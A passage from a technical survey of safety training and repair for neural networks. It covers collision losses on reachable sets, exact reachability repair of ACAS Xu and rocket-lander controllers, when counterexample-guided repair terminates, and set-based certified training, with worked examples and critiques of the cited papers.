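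Robotics researchers use a closely related measure for solid objects. Tracy, Howell and Manchester (2022), in *Differentiable Collision Detection for a Set of Convex Primitives*, scale two shapes about their own centres by a common factor and find the smallest factor at which they meet. A factor above 1 means that the full-size shapes are apart, and a factor below 1 means that they overlap. Tracy and colleagues prefer this factor to the closest distance between the shapes, which is zero for every overlap, however deep, and so doesn't indicate how to separate them. The scaling factor keeps changing as the overlap deepens. *Collision Detection with Analytical Derivatives of Contact Kinematics* (2026) likewise describes it as a continuous measure of collision. Continuity matters even more in safety training, because training starts from an overlap.

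### One interval against another

With a single output and a single piece, the LP has a formula for its solution. Let the piece have centre $c_1$ and radius $g_1$, and let the unsafe region have centre $c_2$ and radius $g_2$. A common point requires

$$c_2 - c_1 = g_1 z_1 - g_2 z_2.$$

If no coefficient exceeds $v$ in size, the right-hand side can reach at most $v(g_1 + g_2)$. The smallest sufficient bound is therefore

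$$v^* = \frac{|c_2 - c_1|}{g_1 + g_2}.$$

If the reachable set is $[0, 2]$ and the unsafe region is $[1.5, 2.5]$, the centres are 1 and 2, the radii are 1 and 0.5, and $v^* = 1/1.5 = 0.667$. Shrinking both intervals to two thirds of their size gives $[0.333, 1.667]$ and $[1.667, 2.333]$, which just touch. The loss is 0.333.

When $c_1$ is below $c_2$, the slopes of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c_1} = \frac{1}{g_1 + g_2} = 0.667, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial g_1} = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{(g_1 + g_2)^2} = 0.444.$$

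Both derivatives are positive, so a gradient step lowers the centre and the radius. With a step size of 0.5, the centre falls from 1 to 0.667 and the radius from 1 to 0.778. The new reachable set is approximately $[-0.11, 1.44]$, which no longer intersects the unsafe region. Its loss is about $-0.04$.

The network $y = x + 1$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, has this reachable set. Its bias is the set's centre and its weight is the radius, so the step changes the function to $y = 0.778x + 0.667$. In a larger network, the same weights influence both the centre and the radius.

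The slope for the radius is $v^*$ times the slope for the centre. When the sets barely overlap, $v^*$ is close to 1, so a step moves and shrinks the set by nearly equal amounts. When they overlap deeply, $v^*$ is small, so the step mainly moves the set. If the two centres coincide, $v^*$ and the slope for the radius are both zero, and the formula has a kink, so it doesn't determine which direction to move the set.

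The value of $v^*$ also depends on how the reachable set is written, so the size of the loss, and hence of the correction, does not measure the overlap alone. For example, the network $y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, again with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, also has the outputs $[0, 2]$. The exact split describes its "on" piece as $y = 2z$ with $z = 0.5(1 + t)$, which has its nominal centre at 0 instead of 1. A common point with the unsafe region requires $2z = 2 + 0.5u$, where $u$ is the coefficient of the unsafe region. Since $v$ limits $z$, $t$ and $u$ alike, its smallest possible value is 0.8. The loss is therefore 0.2 instead of 0.333, although the reachable set and the unsafe region are unchanged. Both descriptions still give the same answer about safety, because an empty intersection has $v^* > 1$ in either one.

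### Differentiating the optimality conditions

For sets with more dimensions and equations, $v^*$ has no such simple formula, so its gradient has to come from the solution of the LP. Chung and colleagues follow *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017), which placed optimisation problems inside neural networks as layers.

The approach uses the equations that every optimal solution satisfies. Each constraint of the LP receives a multiplier, a number that measures how much the best value would change if the constraint shifted slightly. Let $\nu$ contain the multipliers of the equations $Az = b$, and let $\lambda_j^+$ and $\lambda_j^-$ be the multipliers of $z_j \le v$ and $-v \le z_j$, none of them negative. At an optimal solution,

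$$A^\top \nu + \lambda^+ - \lambda^- = 0, \qquad \sum_j (\lambda_j^+ + \lambda_j^-) = 1, \qquad Az = b,$$

$$\lambda_j^+ (z_j - v) = 0, \qquad \lambda_j^- (z_j + v) = 0.$$

The conditions on the second line mean that a limit can affect the optimum only if the solution reaches it. If $A$ and $b$ change slightly, the new solution must satisfy the same conditions. To first order, the changes in $z$, $v$ and the multipliers therefore satisfy a system of linear equations. Solving it gives the derivative of $v^*$ with respect to any entry of $A$ or $b$, and the chain rule then gives the derivatives with respect to the weights and biases.

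Chung and colleagues justify this step by saying that the LP always has a feasible solution, but feasibility alone does not guarantee differentiability. Amos and Kolter's differentiability theorem assumes a strictly convex problem, which has only one optimal solution, while an LP can have many. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) lists the usual conditions, including that the linear system's matrix is invertible.

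Ordinary sets can violate this condition. Suppose both sets are boxes in the plane, with the radii of the interval example in each direction and centres 1 apart horizontally and 0.1 apart vertically. Closing the horizontal gap requires coefficients of 0.667. Coefficients of only 0.067 would close the vertical gap, so the vertical coefficients can take many values without changing $v^*$. The linear program therefore has no unique solution to differentiate, and the matrix is singular.

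Fortunately, the loss needs only the derivative of the optimal value. Tracy and colleagues point out that a simpler calculation then suffices, in which the solution and the multipliers stay fixed while the data change. For this LP it gives

$$\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial b} = -\nu, \qquad \frac{\partial v^*}{\partial A} = \nu z^\top.$$

In the interval example, $A = (g_1, -g_2)$, $b = c_2 - c_1$, $\nu = -0.667$ and $z_1 = 0.667$. The formulas give $v^*$ a slope of $-0.444$ with respect to $g_1$ and $-0.667$ with respect to $c_1$. The loss is $1 - v^*$, so its slopes are 0.444 and 0.667, as before. In the two-box example, the multiplier of the vertical equation is zero, so the undetermined coefficients do not affect the slopes for the vertical centre and radius. The loss still has kinks where several multipliers or coefficients give different slopes, but only for exceptional weights.

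Chung and colleagues used CVXPYLayers, a library that converts a convex problem to a standard form and automatically differentiates its optimality conditions. The differentiation itself can be fast. For example, using a solver built for small problems, Tracy and colleagues computed the scaling factor for polytopes in 5.9 microseconds on average and differentiated it in 1.4 microseconds.

The gradient from the LP can also adjust weights that the gradient from a single unsafe sample leaves unchanged. If a neuron is off for that sample, the slope of its ReLU is zero, so the weights leading into it receive no gradient. The LP still includes those weights in the equation for the piece's boundary, so changing them moves the boundary. This does not always help, because inputs that leave one piece enter its neighbour, which may also overlap the unsafe region.

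### The experiment

Chung and colleagues tested the method on a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 ReLU neurons and two outputs, which has 52 weights and biases. They trained it to approximate a function with outputs $\sin x_2 + x_1^2$ and $\sin x_1 + x_2^2$, where both inputs range from $-1$ to $1$. The unsafe region was the square in which both outputs lie between 1 and 2. The target function maps about 5% of the input set (by numerical integration) into this square, including the point $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where both outputs are about 1.84. A safe network must give wrong outputs for these inputs, so the experiment tests how the method handles a conflict between accuracy and safety.

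The training data were 10,000 random inputs with their correct outputs. Each of the 1,000 iterations computed the mean squared error and its gradient over all the data, then the collision loss and its gradient for every active constraint. For comparison, Chung and colleagues also trained a network without the collision loss.

| | Task loss only | With collision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Final task loss | 0.0039 | 0.0127 |
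| Final constraint loss | 0.0575 | 0.0000 |
| Training time | 0.5 seconds | about 5 hours |

The network trained with the collision loss avoided the unsafe square, and its task loss was about three times as high. This increase doesn't show that the method found a poor solution, because the safe network has to give wrong outputs on part of the input set. Chung and colleagues describe the result as a local minimum, so a better safe network may exist. They didn't compare the method with another safety method, such as one based on interval bounds, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the exact set saves.

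The 36,000-fold increase in training time is harder to accept for a network this small. The experiment shows that the gradient works for one function and one convex unsafe region, using a single layer of ReLUs. Chung and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary example. Their split also applies to deeper networks, but they did not train one.

### What "upon convergence" guarantees

Chung and colleagues write that their training "guarantees safety upon convergence". A successful run does end with a proof of safety, because if $v^*$ exceeds 1 for every piece, no input in the set can produce an unsafe output. But this proof comes from the last round of LPs and would be equally valid for a network trained in any other way. The gradient steps don't ensure that training reaches a safe network.

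A small example shows how training can converge to an unsafe one. Keep the unsafe region $[1.5, 2.5]$, fix the radius of the reachable set at 1, and let training adjust only its centre $c_1$. Suppose the task loss is $(c_1 - 1)^2$, so the task favours a centre of 1. The sum of the task loss and the collision loss is

$$(c_1 - 1)^2 + 1 - \frac{2 - c_1}{1.5},$$

which is smallest at $c_1 = 0.667$. There the two gradients cancel, and training has converged. The reachable set is $[-0.333, 1.667]$, which still overlaps the unsafe region, with a collision loss of 0.111.

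Chung and colleagues' formal problem excludes this outcome because it strictly requires an empty collision set. But their implementation follows the gradients of both losses, and they leave more sophisticated constrained optimisation to future work. A larger weight on the collision loss would solve the example. With a weight of 2, the two gradients would cancel only at $c_1 = 0.333$, where the reachable set ends at 1.333 and is safe. In a real network, the required weight is not known in advance.

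The reported constraint loss of 0.0000 is also ambiguous. Constrained zonotopes include their boundaries, so a collision loss of exactly zero means that the reachable set touches the unsafe region and at least one input still has an unsafe output. The paper's safety condition correctly requires a negative loss. If the table reports $1 - v^*$, a value of zero would not meet this condition, and rounding to four decimals could hide a small positive loss. If negative losses count as zero, every safe network would have the same entry. The paper doesn't define how the figure combines the losses of the pieces, so the table alone cannot show whether the network is safe.

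Training until $v^*$ is at least 1.01 for every piece would remove the doubt, because this margin would keep the sets apart and allow for the small numerical errors of an LP solver. The loss has to include the margin too. Otherwise, a program that ignores pieces with negative losses stops moving the sets apart as soon as they separate.

### Most of the pieces are empty

Chung and colleagues attribute the long training time to the number of pieces, which grows exponentially with the layer's width. Ten neurons have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ on/off patterns, and each piece gives an LP with 15 unknowns. Five hours for 1,000 iterations is 18 seconds per iteration, or about 18 milliseconds per pattern.

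Very few of these patterns can occur, because the network has only two inputs. Each neuron in the hidden layer switches along a straight line in the input plane, and the patterns correspond to the regions between the lines. Add the lines one at a time. Line number $k$ crosses each of the earlier $k - 1$ lines at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most $k$ parts, and each part cuts one region in two. The new line therefore adds at most $k$ regions. Starting from one undivided plane, $n$ lines give at most

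$$1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 1 + n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

regions. (When several lines meet at one point or coincide, additional patterns can occur on the lines themselves, but their pieces contain no outputs that the neighbouring pieces lack.)

| Neurons | On/off patterns | Non-empty pieces, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 466 |

So at least 968 of the 1,024 patterns in the experiment contributed nothing to the exact reachable set. If every pattern took the same time, the other 56 would account for about 16 minutes of the five hours.

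Chung and colleagues mention that a program can discard empty pieces after each ReLU layer, using the same LP to check for emptiness, but by then it has already created all $2^n$ pieces. The program can avoid this by splitting the set one neuron at a time and discarding empty pieces after each split. Before the split for neuron $k$, at most $1 + k(k-1)/2$ pieces remain, and each needs two LPs, one for "on" and one for "off". Ten neurons then require at most 350 LPs, and 20 neurons at most 2,700 instead of more than a million.

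Splitting only the neurons that can change sign, as Zhang and Xu do, helps when many neurons are always on or always off over the input set. Some pieces can still be empty, because two neurons may each be on for some inputs but never for the same one. The number of neurons that can change sign also depends on the current weights and can rise again during training.

There are few regions only because the network has few inputs and few neurons. With more inputs, the switching lines become hyperplanes, which divide the space into far more regions. The ACAS Xu networks, which Chung and colleagues name as a future target, have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The first hidden layer alone could produce up to about 2.4 million non-empty regions, and each later layer can split all of them again. That is far fewer than the first layer's $2^{50}$ possible activation patterns, but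 still too many LPs to solve at every training step. The input set of a particular safety property covers only part of the space, so it may intersect fewer regions.

Giving up exactness can reduce the computation further. Zhang and Xu describe a version that encloses each uncertain ReLU in the triangle that Wong and Kolter used, and keeps the whole output in one constrained zonotope. Each uncertain neuron adds four coefficients and three equations, so the 10-neuron network needs at most 40 new coefficients and a single, larger LP. The same collision loss would apply to that set, but the set could again overlap the unsafe region even when the network has no unsafe outputs.

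## 2021 to 2023: repairing networks from their unsafe input regions

Exact reachable sets did reach the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, through a method that trains on the inputs behind each unsafe output. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, start from a trained network that violates a safety property and change its weights until it no longer does, which researchers call repair. Their loop has four steps:

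1. Compute the exact reachable set, one convex piece at a time.
2. Intersect each piece with the unsafe region.
3. Trace every overlap back to the inputs that cause it.
4. Retrain the network on the corners of those input regions, and start again unless there were no overlaps.

### Tracing unsafe outputs back to inputs

The network is affine on the inputs that produce each piece, so if the unsafe part of a piece is a convex polytope, the inputs that produce that part also form a convex polytope. A program can find these inputs without inverting the network if it records both the input and the output for each corner of a piece.

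Yang and colleagues use a representation for this that they introduced earlier in 2021. It stores a polytope as a list of its corners (vertices) and a table, with one row per flat side (facet) and one column per corner, that records which corners lie on which sides. An affine layer changes only the output values at the corners. A ReLU requires cutting the polytope where the neuron's argument is zero. The program checks the sign of the argument at every corner, then adds a new corner at the zero point of each edge that joins a positive corner to a negative one. It uses the table to find which corners share an edge. In a $d$-dimensional polytope with exactly $d$ sides meeting at each corner, two corners share an edge if and only if they have $d - 1$ sides in common.

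The car network from ART illustrates the whole procedure. Its inputs are a speed $v$ from 0 to 5 and an angle $\theta$ from 0.5 to 2.5, and the network wrongly ignores an object when $y_2 - y_1 > 0$. The first neuron is always on. The second neuron's argument, $v - \theta$, is negative at the two corners with $v = 0$ and positive at the two with $v = 5$, so the line $v = \theta$ cuts two edges of the input rectangle, at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(2.5, 2.5)$.

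On the "off" side, $y_2 - y_1$ is negative at all four corners, so this piece is safe. On the "on" side, $y_2 - y_1 = 1.5v - 2.25\theta$. A second cut, where this expression is zero, leaves a region with the corners

$$(0.75,\ 0.5), \quad (5,\ 0.5), \quad (5,\ 2.5), \quad (3.75,\ 2.5).$$

These are all the unsafe inputs. The car ignores every object with $v > 1.5\theta$, which is 55% of the input set.

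In a deep network, most of the computation is on pieces that turn out to be safe. An earlier preprint with the same title, *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021), reduces this computation with a depth-first search. The search follows one piece through the remaining layers before it returns to the next, so it doesn't have to hold all the pieces of a layer in memory. It also skips sets that an enclosure already shows to be safe. The search no longer computes the full reachable set, but the unsafe input regions remain exact.

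Storing corners limits the method to networks with few inputs. A box has 32 corners in five dimensions and 512 in nine, but a box of 784-pixel images has $2^{784}$. A constrained zonotope describes the same box with 784 generators.

### Two ways to retrain

The two versions of the paper use the unsafe corners differently. The 2021 preprint treats them as representative counterexamples. It pairs each one with a corrected output, adds the pairs to the training data and retrains the network.

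The 2022 version gives the corners a loss of their own, which Yang and colleagues describe as the distance between the unsafe reachable set and the safe outputs. If $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the corners of all the unsafe input regions, the loss is

$$L_u = \sum_j \ \min_{\hat y \text{ safe}} \ \lVert \xi(x_j) - \hat y \rVert.$$

The method places the nearest safe output $\hat y$ straight across the closest boundary of the unsafe region and slightly beyond it. In the car example, the corners with $v = 5$ are 4.51 and 1.33 from the safe region, and the other two lie on the boundary, so the loss is 5.83. ART's loss uses only the largest distance. Yang and colleagues argue that all the corners together give more information about the shape of the unsafe set, and using all of them avoids a search for the worst one.

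This loss needs no training data. When training data are available, Yang and colleagues also offer a "minimal repair", which minimises a weighted sum of $L_u$ and the ordinary loss on the data. They define minimal repair as the smallest change to the weights, but they compute the error on the training data, which measures a change in behaviour.

Both versions compute the gradient at a list of points, whereas the linear program of Chung and colleagues differentiates the reachable set itself. The 2022 experiments keep the corner inputs fixed for up to 200 passes of retraining after each reachability analysis. These corners are still better choices than random counterexamples. If retraining moves the outputs at all corners of an unsafe region into a safe half-space, and no neuron switches inside the region, then the network is still affine there and every other input in the region becomes safe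 as well.

If the unsafe region is bounded, the loss can be zero even when the network is unsafe. Yang and colleagues state that the corners always include the unsafe output farthest from safety, which is true if the unsafe region is a half-space but can be false if it is bounded. For example, suppose the network is $y = 2x + 2$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the outputs from 2.5 to 3.5 are unsafe. The reachable set is $[0, 4]$, which covers the unsafe region completely. The unsafe inputs run from 0.25 to 0.75, and the outputs at these two corners are 2.5 and 3.5. Both outputs lie on the boundary of the unsafe region, so the loss is zero although a quarter of the inputs are unsafe. The collision loss of Chung and colleagues is 0.6 here and has a usable slope. The loop would still detect that the network is unsafe, since it checks the overlap separately, but retraining would have no loss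 to reduce. The aircraft properties have unbounded unsafe regions, such as all outputs in which one score is the highest, and this problem did not prevent any of the repairs below.

### Repairing the aircraft networks

The 2021 preprint reports the repair of 11 unsafe networks from HorizontalCAS, a related collision-avoidance system. The 2022 version uses ACAS Xu networks instead and compares the new loss directly with ART. Yang and colleagues count 35 of the 45 networks as unsafe, and attribute the figure of 36 in earlier papers to rounding. They sampled and labelled their data as Lin and colleagues did, so "agreement" again means giving the same advisory as the unrepaired network.

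| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest agreement | Mean agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART, input sets not cut | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% | 99.92% |
| ART, input sets cut | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% | 99.92% |
| Corner loss only | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% | 100% |
| Corner loss and training data | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% | 100% |

On average, a repair with the corner loss alone changed the advisory for about 13 of the 5,000 test inputs, while ART changed about 190. Choosing among six settings for each network improved the results in the last row, but the results in the row above, with a single setting for every network, were almost as good.

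Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to ART's enclosures, which overstate how far the outputs are from safety and so cause unnecessary changes. ART improves when it cuts the input sets, which supports this explanation. So do the results for a network that violated one property and satisfied three others. For two of the satisfied properties, the corner loss left the reachable set almost unchanged, while ART changed it completely. However, the two methods also train differently. During ART's runs, agreement with the original network first fell sharply, in some cases to below 20%, and then recovered. Yang and colleagues suspect that ART first finds a safe network far from the original and then retrains it for accuracy. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the enclosures from the effect of this training procedure.

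The exact method's repair time depends heavily on the size of the input set. For 33 of the 35 networks, a repair took 65.5 seconds on average and 230 at most, compared with an average of 89 seconds for ART with cuts. Repairing the other two, which have properties with large input sets, took 7,173 and 3,635 seconds (about two hours and one hour), while ART took about 90 seconds for each. Across all 35 networks, the exact method averaged about six minutes and ART about 90 seconds.

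### Repairing a rocket lander

The second test involves a simulated rocket that has to land upright on a moving barge. Its controller has nine inputs, which describe the rocket's position, motion and last action, and five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each. It has three outputs: the main engine's thrust, the main engine's angle and the side thrusters. A tanh function squashes the outputs into a fixed range but keeps their signs, and the two safety properties constrain only the outputs' signs. The first property applies when the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side and is still rotating that way, and the engine angle and side thrust of its last action each countered the tilt or were zero. In the next action, at least one of the two must counter the tilt. The second property is the mirror image of the first.

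This task has no table of correct outputs. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards, and the repair also uses reinforcement learning. The reachability analysis finds the unsafe states as before. The program then starts a simulated landing from each corner of the unsafe regions and gives every unsafe action a penalty equal to the lowest reward in the original training. Training mixes these landings with the old experience. The repair doesn't use the distance to the safe outputs, so the experiment tests the search for unsafe inputs but not the corner loss.

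Yang and colleagues repaired three unsafe controllers five times each. All 15 runs produced a controller that satisfied both properties, after two to six rounds and 5 to 44 minutes. The average reward over 1,000 landings rose in 11 runs, by up to 8.8%, and fell in the other four, by 0.1%, 3.3%, 8.4% and 16.5%. They call these losses trivial, which is fair for two of them at most. The third controller's best result, a gain of 8.5%, and its worst came from the same starting network, so the outcome depends on chance in training. They did not compare their method with ART on this task.

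### Repairs that undo each other

In the rocket-lander experiments of the 2021 preprint, fixing one property sometimes broke the other. In *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, Kheterpal and Jeannin object more generally that retraining on counterexamples doesn't guarantee that the old ones stay fixed or that no new ones appear. They propose letting the network be unsafe for up to a fixed number of training steps and restoring the last safe weights if it is still unsafe after that, but they report no results.

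This happens because inputs share weights. In the car network, reducing the weight between $v$ and the second neuron corrects the score for a fast object straight ahead, but it also changes the scores of every other input for which that neuron is on. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* avoids this by leaving the weights unchanged and adding a small patch network that changes the function only around the linear region containing the faulty input. This makes the network larger, whereas retraining keeps its size and layout fixed.

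A repair loop that discards earlier counterexamples can in principle keep reintroducing violations it has already fixed. Yang and colleagues compute a new set of corners in each round, and only the optional training data constrain the rest of the network's behaviour. The preprint does not establish whether the loop always ends.

### When the loop must end

Boetius and colleagues studied this question for a stricter loop, which never forgets a counterexample. They start from the ideal repair problem: minimise a measure of poor performance $J$, such as the training loss, subject to

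$$f(\xi(x)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in Z,$$

where $f$ is negative exactly for unsafe outputs. This is a robust optimisation problem, meaning that it has one constraint for each of infinitely many inputs. Counterexample-guided repair replaces them with a finite list. It minimises $J$ subject to the constraints for the counterexamples found so far, asks a verifier for the input with the lowest $f$, adds that input to the list and repeats. It stops when the lowest $f$ is no longer negative.

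If each minimisation succeeds, old counterexamples can't return, so the loop can only run forever by finding new ones. If it stops, the resulting network also solves the full problem. The finite list of constraints is less restrictive than the infinite one, so a network that is best under the finite list and satisfies all the other constraints must also be best under the infinite one.

Whether the loop stops depends on the model. For a linear model whose input set is a polytope and whose safety requirement is linear, the worst input is always a corner of the input set. There are finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return one that is already on the list. The model already satisfies the constraint for that corner, so its worst case is safe and the loop ends. The same argument applies to a single ReLU neuron with a box of inputs, because its output is monotonic in each input.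 Starting from the worst input, each coordinate can be moved in turn to one end of its range without making the output any safer, and the result is a corner.

| Model | Input set | Counterexample added | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, deep linear network | Polytope | Worst | Always |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Worst, at a corner | Always |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst | Neither proved nor disproved (2023) |
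| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst | Not always |
| Any, including linear regression | Bounded | Any | Not always |

The argument does not hold for ordinary ReLU networks because their worst input can lie anywhere in the input set. For a single linear requirement, the worst input is a corner of one of the pieces that Yang and colleagues compute. But these pieces move whenever the weights change, so the list of possible worst inputs is no longer finite.

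The proof for unbounded input sets uses a network with one adjustable number $t$ and two outputs, $\text{ReLU}(-t)$ and $\text{ReLU}(t - x)$, whose sum must be at least 1 for every real $x$. The loop also tries to minimize the first output, which favors a positive $t$. Every $x \ge t$ is then a counterexample. To correct a counterexample $x$, the loop raises $t$ to at least $x + 1$, and the next counterexample is larger still. Both $t$ and the counterexamples grow without bound, although $t = -1$ would have satisfied the requirement for every $x$.

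The last row of the table matters more in practice, because most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Suppose the model is $y = t - x$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, where $y$ must not be negative and $t$ should be as close to zero as possible, so the answer is $t = 1$. A verifier that looks for the worst input returns $x = 1$, and one repair is enough. But a verifier that may return any counterexample could return $1/6$, then $1/4$, then $3/10$, and so on towards $1/2$. Each repair raises $t$ just far enough to correct the latest input, so the loop never ends and $t$ never passes $1/2$.

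### What happened in practice

Boetius and colleagues then compared the two kinds of verifier on real repairs. They limited each repair of the aircraft and digit networks to three hours.

| Task | Repairs attempted | Success with the worst counterexample | Success with the first one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 34 | 82.5% | 100% |
| MNIST digits, robustness | 50 | 96% | 100% |
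| Particle collisions, robustness | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Database index, error bound | 50 | 92% | 92% |

The verifier without a guarantee did at least as well on every task. Using the worst counterexamples usually reduced the number of repair rounds on the aircraft and digit networks, but finding them took so long that the repair was slower in most cases. Repairs failed because time ran out or because retraining could not correct the counterexamples already found, and none of the failures looked like an endless loop. The difficulties in these experiments were therefore verification time and the training step, which the termination theorems assume will succeed.

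The theory led to a better method for linear models. Since only the corners of the input set matter, a program can impose the constraints for all of them at once and skip the counterexample loop. Boetius and colleagues did this for linear regression models that predict positions in a database, where each property has two corners. With the tighter of two error bounds, 72% of the models met their specification after repair, compared with 58% and 30% for two counterexample-guided methods. The new method finds a solution whenever one exists, so no choice of weights would have made the other 28% meet their specifications.

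### Regions or single points

The ACAS Xu results allow a rough comparison of whole unsafe regions with single counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues used the first counterexample found in each round and repaired all 34 networks, with a median agreement of 99.5% with the originals. The corner loss repaired all 35 of its networks, with a mean agreement of 99.74%. The tests differ in that Boetius and colleagues repaired only one property per network and measured agreement on a grid of more than 24 million inputs after removing the counterexamples. But the figures are close enough that the large advantage over ART can't be credited to the use of regions alone.

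By contrast, most of the networks that Lin and colleagues retrained on counterexamples stayed unsafe. They added the counterexamples to the ordinary training loss, whereas Boetius and colleagues treated each one as a constraint and used a method that penalizes constraints more heavily while the network still violates them. The way a method trains on counterexamples seems to matter at least as much as the number it has.

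Knowing the whole unsafe region still has practical advantages. One analysis finds every violation, whereas a verifier that returns a single counterexample has to run again for each new one. The analysis also shows how much of the input set is unsafe, and the corner loss can repair a network whose training data are lost. However, the method requires a complete exact analysis in every round, so the slowest aircraft repair took two hours and the method is limited to networks with a handful of inputs. A verifier that looks for only one counterexample can stop early in every round except the last, and a fast search can replace it in some rounds. On the MNIST network, which has 784 inputs, Boetius and colleagues first looked for counterexamples by following gradients and called the verifier only when that search failed. This was the fastest method in 70% of the repairs. On ACAS Xu, the same gradient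 search generally found no counterexamples, although every network was unsafe.

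## 2024 to 2026: gradients for whole output sets and losses that prove safety at zero

Exact analysis limited the repair methods to networks with a handful of inputs, but enclosures also work for images with hundreds of pixels. In January 2024, Koller, Ladner and Althoff proposed a new way to train with enclosures in *End-To-End Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*. Earlier certified training, such as DiffAI and interval propagation, lowers the loss at the worst output in the enclosure. Koller and colleagues also measure the enclosure's size and train the network to shrink it. When the output set is small, all perturbed copies of an image receive similar scores. Verification is also easier, because the error of an enclosure grows with the set it encloses. Koller and colleagues published a revised version in 2025.

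### A loss for position and size

Let the enclosure of the output set be the zonotope of all outputs $c + Gz$. The 2025 loss is

$$L = (1 - \tau)\,\ell(c) + \frac{\tau}{\epsilon}\,F, \qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss of the centre, which trains the network to be accurate. The second contains the F-radius $F$, a measure of the zonotope's size, and $n$ is the number of outputs. Koller and colleagues use the F-radius instead of the volume, which takes far longer to compute. Dividing by the input radius $\epsilon$ keeps the two terms comparable when the input box changes size. The parameter $\tau$, a number between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight.

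The derivative of $F$ with respect to the generator matrix is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial G} = \frac{G}{n^2 F},$$

which is a multiple of $G$ itself. (The paper prints $n$ instead of $n^2$, a constant factor that $\tau$ can absorb.) The derivatives for the centre and the generators, $c'$ and $G'$, again form a zonotope, the gradient set. It assigns to each output $c + Gz$ the gradient $c' + G'z$. For the size term, this gradient is proportional to $Gz$, the displacement of the output from the centre. Since training steps against the gradient, every output moves towards the centre, and those farthest away move the most.

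For example, a network with one output might have the enclosure $1 + 0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2$, which ranges from $-0.4$ to $2.4$. Its F-radius is 1, so the gradients for the two generators are 0.6 and 0.8. The gradient is 1.4 at the highest output, 0 at the centre and $-1.4$ at the lowest output. A step of size 0.1 on the size term alone reduces the generators to 0.54 and 0.72, so the range becomes $-0.26$ to $2.26$.

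If outputs above 1.5 are unsafe, the loss can instead use only the worst output, which gives $2.4 - 1.5 = 0.9$. The upper end of the range is the centre plus both generators, so the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to each of the three. The same step lowers the centre to 0.9 and the generators to 0.5 and 0.7, which gives a range from $-0.3$ to $2.1$. The gradient from the worst output therefore also shrinks the set, and in this example it lowers the upper end faster. A program computes both a gradient set and a single gradient by applying the chain rule to the centre and the generators, so the contrast between them is less sharp than Koller and colleagues' emphasis on it suggests.

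A loss on the worst output becomes zero once the whole range lies below 1.5, and then stops changing the set. The size term, by contrast, doesn't depend on where the unsafe region is, so it keeps shrinking a set that is already safe. If the centre of the set is unsafe, only the classification loss can move the set away.

### Through the activations and back

The method passes the zonotope through affine layers and ReLUs as in the absolute-value example, replacing each uncertain ReLU with a line plus an error. Koller and colleagues use the same construction for two smooth functions, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the logistic sigmoid, and give formulas for the few points where the error can be largest. For tanh between $-1$ and $1$, the result is $0.762x \pm 0.082$. An older enclosure uses the slope at the flatter end of the interval, and its error here is 0.342, about four times as large.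 Koller and colleagues prove that for s-shaped functions like these two, their enclosure's error is never larger than the older one's.

In the backward pass, an affine layer multiplies the gradient set by the transposed weight matrix. Activations are harder because the line and its error both depend on the range of the neuron's argument, which changes with the weights. For example, if the argument of a ReLU is $0 \pm r$, the enclosure is $0.5x + 0.25r \pm 0.25r$. Its total radius is $0.75r$, so the correct derivative with respect to $r$ is 0.75. The 2024 version of the method would obtain 0.5 because it treated the error as fixed and multiplied only by the slope of the line. The 2025 version includes the missing terms.

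The gradient of a weight matrix is then

$$c'\,c^\top + G'\,G^\top,$$

where $c$ and $G$ describe the set entering the layer, and $c'$ and $G'$ contain the gradients for the set leaving it. All the gradients in the set thus combine into one ordinary update.

The method multiplies the computation of ordinary training by the number of generators, which can be as large as the number of inputs and neurons combined. To reduce this, Koller and colleagues carry the activation errors through the network as intervals. They also replace the input box with a zonotope that has only a few generators, which they compute from several adversarial attacks on the image. Like the smaller regions in SABR, this zonotope doesn't cover the whole box, so the trained network needs separate verification.

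### Results on images

In the 2024 experiments, training with sets worked well for small perturbations. The largest MNIST network had seven hidden layers of 250 neurons. For pixel changes of up to 0.01, Koller and colleagues could verify this network on 95.18% of the test images after training with sets, compared with 4.36% after training on adversarial attacks and none after ordinary training.

The method performed poorly at a radius of 0.1. Accuracy on unchanged images was 72.24% for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, 41.78% with five such layers and 33.66% for the largest network. Koller and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors that build up from layer to layer. The enclosures then consist largely of outputs that the network can't produce, and the gradients for these outputs distort training. A second experiment supports this explanation. When they left the errors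 out of the sets during training, the largest network reached 89.52% accuracy, but they could verify it on only 0.02% of the images, compared with 6.18% for the network trained with the errors.

The 2025 version solved this problem on MNIST. It trained ReLU networks with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image, and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. At the same radius of 0.1, accuracy was 98.76%. Koller and colleagues changed the architecture, the backward pass and the measure of size, among other things, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered most.

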